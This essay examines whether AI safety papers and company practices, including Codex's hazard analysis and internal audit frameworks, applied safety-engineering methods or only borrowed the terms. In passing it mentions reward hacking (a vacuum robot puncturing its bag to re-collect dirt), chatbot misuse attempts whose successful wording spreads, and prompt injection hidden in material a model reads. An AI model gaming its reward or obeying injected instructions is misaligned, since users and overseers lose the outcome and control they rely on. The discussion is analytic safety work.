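*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) borrows methods from safety engineering as well as terminology. It defines safety as reducing both risk, where the probabilities of harmful events are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. It then applies four strategies that earlier researchers had found across many industries.

| Strategy | Example from engineering | Counterpart in machine learning |
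|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keep hydrogen out of an airship | Use models that people can interpret, and drop features that do not cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | Make a structure stronger than its expected load requires | Choose the model that does least badly in the worst conditions |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | Let the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person |
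| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and warnings | Design software that guides non-specialists, and publish code and data |

A developer could do any of these things, but Varshney does not explain which to try first, how much is enough or what to record. The Department of Defense, by contrast, lists its controls in a fixed order of preference.

The counterpart for safety reserves has a formula. Let *R*(*h*, *θ*) be the risk of model *h* under conditions *θ*, and let *R*\*(*θ*) be the risk of the best model for those conditions. Varshney suggests choosing the model whose largest value of *R*(*h*, *θ*) / *R*\*(*θ*) is smallest. Suppose a diagnostic model will see 90% of its patients in a hospital like the one that supplied its training data and 10% in a clinic with different equipment. The best achievable error rates are 2% in the hospital and 4% in the clinic. Model A has error rates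 of 2% and 12%, and model B has 3% and 6%. Model A has the lower average error rate, 3.0% against 3.3%, but its worst ratio is 3 and model B's is 1.5, so the formula selects model B.

This is a useful way to choose a model, but it is not an engineering safety factor. A beam's safety factor is the load it can bear divided by the load it was designed for, so a larger number means more spare strength. Varshney's ratio is best when it is small, and model B has no spare strength, since it still misdiagnoses 6% of the clinic's patients. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which applies the same four strategies, describes a safety margin as the difference between a model's performance in training and in the open world. A developer would want to make this difference as small as possible, although engineers want a safety margin to be wide.

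The safe-fail strategy comes closest to a working rule. Machine learning researchers already had models that declined to answer when a case lay close to the boundary between two categories. Varshney warns that distance from the boundary means little where the model had no training examples, and recommends that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features. A team would still have to decide what counts as rare and who examines those cases. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), a later paper on the same strategies, sets a stricter condition for inherently safe design. Explaining an opaque model afterwards does not qualify, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses to make its predictions.

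Varshney calls the strategies "far from fully developed" and the paper a foundation for a research agenda. He also leaves for future work the difference between nominal safety (meeting the regulations) and substantive safety (how the system performs over the long term), which is why the Nimrod's safety case failed.

The word "assurance" also changed its meaning. In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates the division with a robot vacuum cleaner. If its designers reward it for collecting dirt, it may puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever, which is a specification problem. Breaking a vase because it has never encountered one is a robustness problem. Assurance concerns whether people can understand the robot's decisions and switch it off safely.

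In safety engineering, "assurance argument" is another name for a safety case. A working off switch could serve as evidence in a safety case, but DeepMind's use of "assurance" does not require anyone to write one.

DeepMind had a repeatable procedure for part of this work. Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) published a set of small simulated worlds in which a learning program sees one score and the researchers keep another, hidden score for safe behaviour. A problem is one of specification if the two scores differ and one of robustness if they match. Other teams could run the same tests, but these are experiments on learning programs and do not lead to a decision about a product.

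On its website, in *We want AI to benefit the world*, DeepMind compares its work on the three areas to software engineering's best practices for security and reliability. DeepMind says only that its teams "develop approaches", but a reader outside the field could easily take the comparison to mean that established practices already existed.

### A catalogue with a process attached

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 17 ways a machine learning system can fail. Eleven are deliberate attacks, such as contaminating the training data, and six are unintended, including reward hacking and testing a system only in unrealistic conditions. The authors, from Microsoft and Harvard, revised the list after trying it out with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners.

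"Failure mode" is a term from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team works out the failure modes of its own product part by part. This catalogue is instead a ready-made list. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) compares the catalogue's entries to those in Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists general types of security weakness, rather than to those in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which numbers individual flaws in particular products.

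Unlike the other papers, the catalogue came with steps to follow. Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its software development process company-wide. It gave engineers building machine learning systems a threat model to work through before deployment, and gave security incident responders a standard way to classify flaws. A companion guide, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, matched attacks with defences that the company said already protected its products.

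These steps came from computer security. After the CodeRed worm hit Microsoft's server software in 2001, the company stopped developing new software for two months in 2002 to fix known security bugs. The review process that grew out of this became standard in much of the industry. In a later study of other organisations, Microsoft credited the process with a 45% fall in reported vulnerabilities from Windows XP to Windows Vista, although other changes between the versions may have helped.

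Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a guide for deciding which machine learning flaws are most urgent, but restricted it to deliberate attacks. An engineer could use it to respond to contaminated training data, but not to a model that failed because nobody had tested it in realistic conditions. The catalogue defined such unintended failures, which are the closest to safety engineering, but the guide's procedure did not cover them.

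Few other organisations had even the security half. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their machine learning systems. The paper also gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently by adding the three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on such systems, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, so companies elsewhere may have been even less prepared. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study of 72 participants that also found low awareness.

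Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) says the company made its risk assessment "in the spirit of" existing frameworks. That wording does not commit Microsoft to any particular requirement, and the company did not claim to meet an outside standard. Five years later, it was still expanding its development process to cover AI-specific security concerns (Microsoft 2026).

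### How much do extra layers help?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its agenda with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason made famous. In the model, each defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The paper's slices are four areas of research: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which covers the wider setting in which people use AI. The paper calls the picture highly simplified. It shows that several imperfect defences are better than one but doesn't measure how much they reduce the risk.

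Engineers who design chemical plants calculate this with layer of protection analysis. They take one event at a time, such as a tank overflowing, and count a safeguard as a layer only if it meets four conditions:

- *Specific*: it prevents or limits this particular event.
- *Independent*: neither the cause of the event nor the failure of another layer can disable it.
- *Dependable*: the engineers know how often it fails when needed.
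- *Auditable*: someone can test it and check the records.

Engineers then multiply the yearly frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose a faulty controller would overfill a tank 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm tells an operator to stop the pump, an automatic valve closes the inlet, and a wall around the tank contains any spill. If each safeguard independently fails one time in ten, a spill escapes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

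An engineer then notices that the alarm and the valve use the same level sensor. If the sensor sticks, both fail, so they count as one layer and the answer becomes 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years. A company that tolerates one escape in 5,000 years would have accepted the first answer, but now has to buy another sensor.

Counting the alarm and the valve as one layer is deliberately cautious. Suppose their shared sensor fails only 2% of the time, and separate faults in the alarm and the valve bring each one's total failure rate to 10%. They then fail together about 2.7% of the time, and a spill escapes about 0.00027 times a year. This is still nearly three times the rate for independent layers, and higher than the company accepts.

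Nobody could make this calculation from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. It would have needed:

1. *An event and its frequency.* "A user gets working bomb instructions from a chatbot" would do, with an estimate of how many people try each year. The paper's broad categories, such as "unknown unknowns", are not events that anyone can count.
2. *Actual safeguards.* Monitoring is a field of research, while a particular filter on the chatbot's answers is a layer.
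3. *Failure rates.* Hendrycks and colleagues mention that detectors of unusual images still could not reliably flag random noise, which is a warning about dependability but not a rate.
4. *Evidence of independence.* They describe the four problems as interdependent. An input that fools the chatbot may also fool the filter, particularly if the developer trained both on the same examples.
5. *A tolerable frequency* to compare with the answer.

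Attackers make failure rates harder to calculate because, unlike a stuck sensor, they look for weak points. Suppose three independent layers each stop nine out of ten attempts to misuse a chatbot. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so at 1,000 attempts a day, about one a day gets through. If whoever succeeds shares the wording, others can reuse it, and the old failure rates no longer apply.

Before 2023, researchers could measure how often a particular safety layer in a narrow system missed a particular kind of failure. In tests of SMIRK, a simulated braking system, the safety cage let through roughly one false detection in 13.

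*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) came a little closer to a calculation than *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had a year earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A safeguard that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so one that works 90% of the time has one nine and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. The tank's three layers would have three nines together if they were independent, and two if the alarm and the valve counted as one. But Hendrycks and Mazeika do not calculate the nines of any AI safeguard. They also write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, but note that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction".

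They do not calculate more because, in their view, tracing an accident along a single chain of causes misses feedback loops, commercial pressure and a poor safety culture. Layer of protection analysis relies on such a chain, and it may be impossible to identify the event that begins a harm such as the gradual erosion of public knowledge. This is a good argument against calculating a misleading number. It also means that the Swiss cheese model can encourage researchers to work on several defences, but they cannot use it to judge when a system has enough of them.

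Hendrycks and colleagues also took four categories of risk from the US Quadrennial Defense Review of 2001, a review of defence planning, and not from the system safety standard MIL-STD-882E. They replaced one category, personnel management, with the risk that an individual machine learning system operates unreliably. They then used tables of ticks to show which research problems might reduce which risks. Each tick records the researchers' judgement about a field, not a control that anyone could test.

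They expect methods for ordinary software not to carry over to machine learning, because a trained model runs on numerical weights that people cannot read, not on explicit instructions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar point. This is a fair reason to borrow ideas from safety engineering without its procedures, but doing so weakens the appeal to experience. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the borrowed concepts because they have "withstood the test of time across dozens of industries". Those industries used the concepts with calculations, inspections and records, so their success is only weak evidence for the concepts alone.

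### A form to fill in

Hendrycks and Mazeika also produced the X-risk sheet, a form on which researchers assess how their own work affects existential risk, meaning the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Some of its 15 questions, such as which hazards the work directly reduces, need a written answer. Others have a box to tick, for example if the method would require a developer to give up capability or money. Each question comes with an explanation, and the paper includes completed sheets for five papers.

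One of these covers adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on inputs altered to fool it. The sheet lists the failures that the technique might prevent, including an AI system that exploits flaws in its own objective. The box for competitive pressure is ticked because the technique makes training more expensive and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. A note adds that, for these reasons, most real-world image classifiers do not use it, an inconvenient fact that an ordinary abstract might well leave out.

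The sheet is more than a metaphor because a second team could use it too. But it has no scoring rules, and under its instructions no single answer settles whether the work helps. It does not ask researchers to test the claimed benefit in a working system, and no answer obliges them to change or stop a project. The question headed "Red Teaming" asks researchers to think of drawbacks to their own work, whereas in security an independent team does the attacking. The completed sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of text games for testing whether AI agents behave morally, uses the phrase "our work", so its writers were judging their own research.

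The form also has no place to record risk acceptance. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that nobody can tolerate an existential catastrophe even once, so developers should keep adding nines of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%, and so on). That ideal is hard to dispute, but a developer releasing a model always accepts some risk, and engineers would want to know how much and who agreed to it.

### Does a research agenda have to pass?

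A researcher could object that the tests are unfair to these papers, because Amodei and colleagues wanted to find problems ready for experiments and Varshney wanted to start a line of research. Neither told the public that a system was safe. Similarly, medical researchers can propose a new line of study without having to run a hospital's safety system.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini support part of this objection. They argue that calling AI safety a branch of safety engineering is informative only if engineering has distinctive methods and AI safety work applies them. Otherwise the claim means only that both fields try to prevent harm. But a definition that required those methods, they say, would exclude valuable work, such as philosophical arguments about the goals of advanced AI and proposals to license large models. They prefer to define the field by its aim of reducing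 harm, so a research agenda can belong to AI safety without being engineering.

Their argument supports counting the papers as part of the field, but it doesn't justify the papers' use of engineering terms. It also requires the field as a whole to have borrowed the methods along with the terms, as the five tests require of a single practice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply this condition more loosely. They accept that research on badly specified rewards can be understood as hazard identification, even if nobody keeps a log. The tests are stricter because they are meant for outsiders deciding how much to trust a practice, not for scholars deciding what belongs to a discipline.

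Saying that a research agenda uses an engineering term as a metaphor is therefore not a criticism of the agenda. It is a problem, however, if a company cites the agenda, or the Swiss cheese diagram, as evidence about a product.

### Scores

The tests for independent review and decision authority do not apply to the four research agendas, which had no release to review or stop. The test for records still applies, because the study of the underwater vehicle showed that researchers can trace hazards to remedies without releasing anything.

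| Practice | Documented procedure | Traceable records | Independent review | Decision authority | Conformance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Accidents" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Failed | Failed | Does not apply | Does not apply | Failed | Metaphor |
| Varshney's four strategies | Failed | Failed | Does not apply | Does not apply | Failed | Metaphor |
| DeepMind's specification, robustness and assurance | Failed | Failed | Does not apply | Does not apply | Failed | Metaphor |
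| Microsoft's catalogue and its guides | Partly passed | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | Failed | Partial method |
| Layered defence in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | Failed | Failed | Does not apply | Does not apply | Failed | Metaphor |
| X-risk sheets | Partly passed | Partly passed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Partial method |

The partial pass for the X-risk sheets' records is generous, because the completed sheets link real techniques to hazards that are still speculative. The verdict on Microsoft is provisional. No public document shows that a threat model ever delayed or changed one of its products, but its internal files might.

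## OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

Unlike most researchers who borrowed engineering terms, OpenAI had a product when it analysed the hazards of Codex, a language model that writes computer code from a user's description of what a program should do. The company made Codex by further training its GPT models on public code from the website GitHub. A production version powers GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type.

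Two papers describe the analysis. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex and summarised its hazards. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explained the method and published part of the hazard table. Chen and colleagues studied research versions of Codex. They caution that they do not give a full account of any product's safety features, and call their analysis "only one milestone" in a larger effort.

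### Capabilities before hazards

The team measured what Codex could do before rating its hazards. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that this order may seem counter-intuitive. They explain that a risk assessment normally starts from knowledge of a system's limits and failure modes, which nobody yet had for language models.

They began with formal specifications, which are exact mathematical descriptions of what a program must do. Specialists already had ways to judge how complex these are. The team adapted them to requests in ordinary English and tested Codex on increasingly difficult ones:

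- *Variables.* Codex coped with two or three related quantities but struggled with four or more.
- *Rules over time.* It could follow a simple rule, such as never dividing by zero, but failed on more complex and unusual ones.
- *Simultaneous processes.* It produced no correct solution when several processes had to run at once and stay in step.
- *Architecture.* It worked best on a single function or module, and could not plan a system with many parts, such as the software for an aircraft.

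An expert had to interpret the outputs by hand, and Khlaaf and colleagues describe the results in words, not scores. Another expert might have judged the outputs differently.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. They also tested it on chains of simple instructions, such as converting text to lower case. Each added instruction cut the success rate by a factor of about two to three. At that rate, five more instructions would leave between 1/32 and 1/243 of the original success rate. This was good evidence that the Codex of 2021 could not write a large system by itself.

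### How the team rated a hazard

The team looked for hazards in six areas: the uses of the model, its alignment with the user's intentions, the design of the surrounding system, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They then rated each hazard's severity and probability.

For probability they used the Department of Defense's five levels, from "frequent" to "improbable". They rewrote the severity categories, because they thought the usual definitions missed many of the harms that language models can do:

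1. *Catastrophic*: death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", loss of a system, or irreversible and significant environmental damage.
2. *Critical*: harm that may put several people in hospital, including through incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination. This category also covers consequential errors that affect many people.
3. *Major*: an injury or consequential error that affects a few people.
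4. *Minor*: an injury or error with no long-term harm.

Adding categories for manipulation and discrimination was sensible, since a standard written for weapons has none. But the new definitions conflict. Khlaaf and colleagues define "direct harm" elsewhere to include emotional injury, such as suffering caused by abusive text. If the definitions are taken literally, a single hurtful message would be catastrophic, although an injury to a few people is only "major". A second team using the framework would have to guess which definition to follow.

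Severity and probability together give a hazard risk index, which determines what happens next. For instance, a critical hazard that is probable is a 2B.

| Probability | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Major (3) | Minor (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Stop | Stop | Stop | Management review |
| Probable (B) | Stop | Stop | Upper management decides | Management review |
| Occasional (C) | Stop | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Accept |
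| Remote (D) | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Management review | Accept |
| Improbable (E) | Management review | Management review | Management review | Accept |

"Stop" is short for "Unacceptable; stop operations and rectify immediately". In the middle group, upper management must accept or reject the risk.

Khlaaf and colleagues cite the 2012 edition of the military standard, but their grouping of the codes is identical to an example in an older edition, *MIL-STD-882C*. That edition leaves the middle group to the "managing activity", the government body that oversees the contractor. It also warns officials that contractors have conflicting incentives, because they often profit from the design changes needed to fix hazards. OpenAI's version gives the decision to management, and no outside body takes the government's role. OpenAI would lose money by delaying a product,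 though it would not profit from fixing hazards as a contractor often does.

The team also departed from MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 edition, by rating software on its probability of harm instead of its degree of control over a machine. A good argument for this change is that code from Codex could end up in a computer game or a medical pump, so the model has no fixed degree of control over a machine. The team did not make this argument or mention the change.

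In the last steps, the team chose controls, rated each hazard again and listed ways to verify the controls. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend choosing controls that make the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a British principle that weighs the gain in safety against the cost.

### What justifies the new ratings?

Khlaaf and colleagues did not publish the full list of hazards, for lack of space. They published three simplified sample rows.

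| Hazard | First rating | Proposed controls | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses Codex to help build a weapon or another safety-critical system | 1E: management review | Limits on the rate of use and on the generation of helper functions | 3E: management review |
| Codex writes biased code, such as a program that recognises only two genders | 2B: stop | Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation, more careful selection of data | 2C: upper management decides |
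| Codex adds more bugs to a program that already has one | 2B: stop | Code-checking tools, targeted training, documentation | 2C: upper management decides |

The capability tests support the "improbable" rating in the first row, since Codex could not handle anything as large as a weapons system. It is harder to see why the severity falls from catastrophic to major, because if a weapon kills someone, the harm is the same however slowly Codex wrote the code. Limiting use should make success rarer, since Codex solved far fewer problems with one attempt than with 100, but that is a reason to lower the probability rather than the severity. The probability was already at the lowest level, so perhaps the team could reduce only the severity. A more generous explanation is that without helper functions Codex could supply only small fragments of code, which would do less damage. Khlaaf and colleagues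 give neither explanation. The change makes no practical difference, since 1E and 3E both lead to management review.

In the second row, the change decides whether operations have to stop. "Probable" seems fair there, because Chen and colleagues found many biased completions. When they gave Codex the first line of a function called "gender", it often wrote code that allowed for only two. For "race", several completions offered only "white", "black" and "none". In a few cases, Codex completed code that classified people by age and then suggested classifying them by emotion.

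The "Critical" rating is less obvious. A form that offers only two genders is unlikely to put several people in hospital, though biased code in a bank's lending software could cause consequential errors for many people. Khlaaf and colleagues explain that the distribution of the harm was a critical consideration, because the harm may fall mainly on particular groups. But the index has no scale for distribution, so a reader cannot tell how much it affected the rating.

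No published test supports lowering the likelihood from "probable" to "occasional". Chen and colleagues examined the unfiltered output of research models and did not measure how much the controls reduced the frequency of biased code. In 2023 Khlaaf used almost the same hazard as an informal example and rated it critical and occasional, or 2C, without mentioning any controls. Two careful analysts could easily differ by one letter, and that difference determines whether a company must stop.

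The third row has the best evidence for its first rating. Chen and colleagues gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, even though it could do better. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap was wider for larger models. In a separate test of about 30,000 samples, Codex often used clearly insecure encryption settings.

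Code-checking tools would probably catch some of these bugs, but Khlaaf and colleagues note that formal verification, the most rigorous kind of check, does not suit Python and the other languages Codex mainly wrote. They again give no test result to support the lower rating.

Near the end of their paper, they concede that the amount by which each control lowers the index is "still an open question". In defence terms, the second ratings are therefore targets, and nobody has shown that the controls achieve them. The column heading in the original table, "Effect of Control on HRI", could easily lead a reader to think the reductions had been demonstrated.

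Controls sometimes work less well than expected. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company limited the length of GPT-3's output because it worried about long pieces of propaganda. A pilot study later showed that the limits had little effect on policy violations.

### Did the rules govern the release?

Codex already powered Copilot when Chen and colleagues published their paper in July 2021. If biased completions were still rated 2B then, OpenAI's own rule required the company to stop operations. If the controls had reduced them to 2C, someone in upper management had to accept or reject the risk. A defence acceptance would record who made that decision, when, and for which version of the model, but neither paper gives these details. The rule also doesn't require the decision to come before the public uses the product.

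OpenAI describes its approach to releases in more general terms. It analysed risks before deployment, gave small groups early access, limited the rate of use and reviewed major deployments afterwards. By March 2022 it had ended the waiting list for its models because it was more confident that it could detect misuse. These precautions are sensible, but OpenAI does not connect any of them to the risk index.

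OpenAI designed its first usage guidelines and detection systems around risks that it expected from internal and external research, including malware written with Codex. The hazard analysis may have been part of that research. OpenAI then encountered misuse that had not featured prominently in its initial assessments, such as spam for dubious medical products.

The papers also show little sign of independent review. The 2022 paper's five authors all did the work while at OpenAI. Chen and colleagues thank 22 people for discussions and comments on drafts, including outsiders such as the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell. They also monitored online forums, where they found nobody discussing the use of language models to write malware, and talked to professional threat analysts about possible misuse. These conversations may well have improved the analysis, but the papers do not show that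 any outsider saw the full list of hazards, checked the ratings or had the power to reject them.

### Defining the use first

In March 2023 Khlaaf, by then at the security company Trail of Bits, criticised her own earlier framework. She wrote that hazard sources such as "Application" were too general to help analysts find hazards systematically, and that the 2022 paper left it unclear how to apply the method to a model with many uses. The row on biased code illustrates both problems. Its source is "Application - All usages", so one rating has to cover both a computer game and hospital triage software.

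As a remedy, Khlaaf proposes that analysts first define the model's operational design domain, or working conditions. She divides it into five categories:

- *Application*: the field in which people will use the system, such as health or finance.
- *Users and agents*: everyone involved, from end users to the people whose data trained the model.
- *Vector*: the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface.
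- *Protected characteristics*: race, age, disability and others.
- *Assets*: what the organisation could lose, including data, money and staff.

Analysts choose an application and then work through combinations of the other categories. Suppose a hospital's programmers use Codex to write a system for booking appointments. An analyst considering the combination of patients, training data and disability might realise that Codex could imitate old booking programs that have no way to request wheelchair access. The team could then estimate how many patients this would affect, and test for it by asking Codex to write the booking form many times. Both would be much harder if the analyst had noted only that Codex writes biased code.

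The drawback is the number of combinations. Khlaaf lists eight main kinds of user or agent, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets, which makes 1,064 combinations for a single application before anyone considers the vectors. Analysts could dismiss most of them quickly, but Khlaaf wants them to consider every category, even those that don't look risky, and gives no rule for when to stop.

Each intended use needs its own assessment, so the developer of a general-purpose product would have to either limit customers to the uses it had assessed or release the product for uses that nobody had examined. Many developers would resist limiting customers for commercial reasons, but for a safety engineer that restriction is the main benefit of defining a domain.

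The proposal improves the search for hazards more than it improves the ratings. Khlaaf's template includes a skin cancer detector that might miss cancers on darker skin because its training data under-represented such cases. She rates this hazard 2B but leaves the spaces for controls and the final rating blank.

### Later coding models

OpenAI has organised its public assessments of later coding models differently. In its system card (a safety report published with a model) for codex-1, OpenAI concentrates on four product-specific risks, including users asking it to write malicious software. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warns that internet access can expose users to leaked passwords, code with licence restrictions and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

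OpenAI also classifies its models under its internal Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity. The framework requires a model at this level to have safeguards that meet a set standard before OpenAI deploys it externally, according to an extract in The Decoder.

The Preparedness Framework, like the Codex analysis, starts from what the model can do. It then ties safeguards directly to capability levels, which avoids the guesses about probability that weakened the Codex ratings. But a threshold for hacking ability does not cover biased code or ordinary bugs, two of the three hazards in the published rows.

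The change in OpenAI's view of cyber risk also shows how quickly a risk rating can become outdated. In 2021 Chen and colleagues judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to developing malware. The 1E rating for safety-critical systems likewise depended on what Codex could not yet do, so OpenAI would have had to revise that rating as its models improved. Khlaaf and colleagues anticipated this and listed continuous evaluation as the way to verify the controls.

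### Scores

These later documents do not count towards the score, which covers the analysis as OpenAI published it in 2021 and 2022.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documented procedure | Partly passed | Another team could follow the main steps, but would have to guess how to search for hazards, how to rate "direct harm" and when to stop. |
| Traceable records | Partly passed | Three rows link a hazard to controls and to planned checks. They include no test results or signatures. |
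| Independent review | No public evidence | Outsiders commented on drafts, but the papers do not show that they checked the ratings. |
| Decision authority | Partly passed | A written rule assigns each level of risk to a level of management, without naming anyone. |
| Conformance | Failed | Khlaaf and colleagues call their approach "reminiscent of" a preliminary system hazard analysis, which is not a claim to meet a standard. They explain the new severity categories but not their other changes. |

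The partial pass for decision authority is based only on the written rule. No public record shows that OpenAI applied the rule to Codex or Copilot, so a stricter reader could change the rating to "no public evidence".

The analysis is a *partial method* under either reading. To count as a full method, it would need a complete procedure, some independent review, and a finding that demonstrably changed a decision about the product. This verdict is provisional because OpenAI's unpublished hazard list and release records could supply what is missing.

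## Internal audit frameworks and what practitioners did with them

OpenAI's hazard analysis covered one model, but a company that releases many products needs a routine it can repeat for each. In January 2020, nine researchers, eight of them at Google, published one in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020). In their internal audit, a dedicated team of employees checks a product against the company's ethical principles before launch. They recommend a process that is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

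The argument for having employees do the audit is that they have more access. Outside auditors can usually test only a finished product's outputs, often after it has harmed someone. Employees can also examine the training data and earlier versions of the model, and interview the engineers.

### The five stages

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for, whom it could harm and which principles apply | Ethical review of the use; social impact assessment; the product team's requirements |
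| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and begin an FMEA | Stakeholder map; interview transcripts; FMEA |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and note what is missing | Audit checklist; model cards; datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail | Test results; a chart that rates each ethical risk |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers | Remediation plan; design history file; summary report |

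The auditors begin the FMEA during mapping, use its ranking to decide what to test, revise it after the tests, and complete it during reflection. Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had previously used FMEA to examine the ethical risks of a large commercial AI product.

The auditors estimate how likely a failure is from how often it occurred in adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately look for inputs that cause trouble. This step is doubtful because the failure rate depends mostly on how the testers chose the inputs. If a smile detector fails on 30 of 100 faces chosen for their difficulty, the company cannot infer what share of its customers will have the same problem.

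### What the framework took from other industries

Raji and colleagues took FMEA, design checklists and traceability from aerospace. Traceability links each requirement to its source and to the design. They advise against yes-or-no checklist questions because people tick them without thinking.

The ideas of intended use and the design history file both came from medical device practice. Intended use matters because the same image-recognition program could look for cats or for tumours, with very different risks. A design history file holds a manufacturer's evidence of how it designed, tested and changed a device. The AI version would let someone reconstruct the main decisions later.

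The model for the auditors themselves was finance, where internal auditors typically have unrestricted access to people and records.

Much of the pressure behind these practices did not carry over to AI. US law requires medical device makers to maintain design controls, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forced changes in financial auditing. An AI company in 2020 could choose whether to keep a design history file. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that in regulated industries an internal audit is only one of several required checks.

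The audit criteria are also weaker. The paper quotes a software standard that defines an audit as an independent evaluation of conformance to regulations, standards, plans and similar documents. Because no general standard existed, the paper's auditors would use the company's AI principles, which critics had called vague.

### An audit of an imaginary photo booth

Raji and colleagues illustrate the framework with "Company X", a fictional consultancy that has two clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The other wants software to screen reports of child abuse.

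The audit finds that the photo booth, which seems harmless, could exclude autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less common. Company X might respond by training the model on more varied faces and letting customers choose whether to use the feature. For the screening software, a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger, so the company might delay or cancel the project. An audit should influence decisions like these, but the example is hypothetical, so the company loses no money by cancelling.

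A longer worked example for the photo booth includes templates for the recommended documents but leaves out experimental results, the interview transcripts, the design history file and the summary report. A reviewer would need these records to follow a problem from discovery to repair.

The example also appears to contain an error. Company X trains its detector on CelebA, a real collection of celebrity photographs, and the paper gives 85.8% of the faces as darker-skinned and 14.2% as lighter-skinned. These figures are almost certainly reversed. An engineer who relied on them to add photographs of under-represented people would make the imbalance worse. As with the Nimrod's imaginary fire suppression system, checking the documents against each other might not reveal the mistake, but looking at the photographs would.

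The framework leaves some important choices to its users. Each company decides which products to audit, and the format of the risk analysis can vary. Raji and colleagues also ask how similar a model's accuracy must be across groups of people to be acceptable, but leave the answer to future standards.

### Model cards and datasheets

Two of the documents in the artifact collection stage, model cards and datasheets, already existed separately. A model card describes how developers built a model, what it is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet describes a dataset's contents and collection process. Its name comes from electronics, where a datasheet lists a component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

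A developer can complete both without analysing any hazards. In the photo booth example, the model card helps the auditors notice that someone could misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness. Unlike a hazard log, a model card doesn't require anyone to act on that warning. It is still useful evidence for an auditor, but on its own it would earn at most a partial pass for traceable records.

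### A real audit in medicine

By 2022 researchers had carried out a version of the audit on a real system. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted the framework for healthcare and illustrated it with an audit of software that looks for hip fractures in X-rays. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a co-author, had led that audit with another group of colleagues.

The auditors changed the FMEA by scoring severity and frequency from 1 to 4 and dropping the score for detection. A frequency of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. They explained that hospital staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures, so nearly all of them would have received the same detection score. Liu and colleagues also say the risk priority number serves only to rank risks, and they warn against using it as a measure of safety or setting a threshold for it.

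*Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reports that the audited software caught a smaller share of fractures than expected at the decision threshold chosen in advance. The auditors also found several failure modes, meaning conditions in which the software failed repeatedly. They published a detailed breakdown of the FMEA, so outsiders can examine it.

Liu and colleagues give hospitals a larger role than Raji and colleagues gave a product's customers. A hospital usually cannot retrain the model, but it can add human checks, restrict the software to certain patients or stop using it. Its auditors therefore do not have to rely on the developer to act.

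This is good evidence that a second team could use the framework with changes. The audit covered one narrow medical task before clinical use, so it provides little evidence about routine practice at technology companies.

### What companies were doing in 2022

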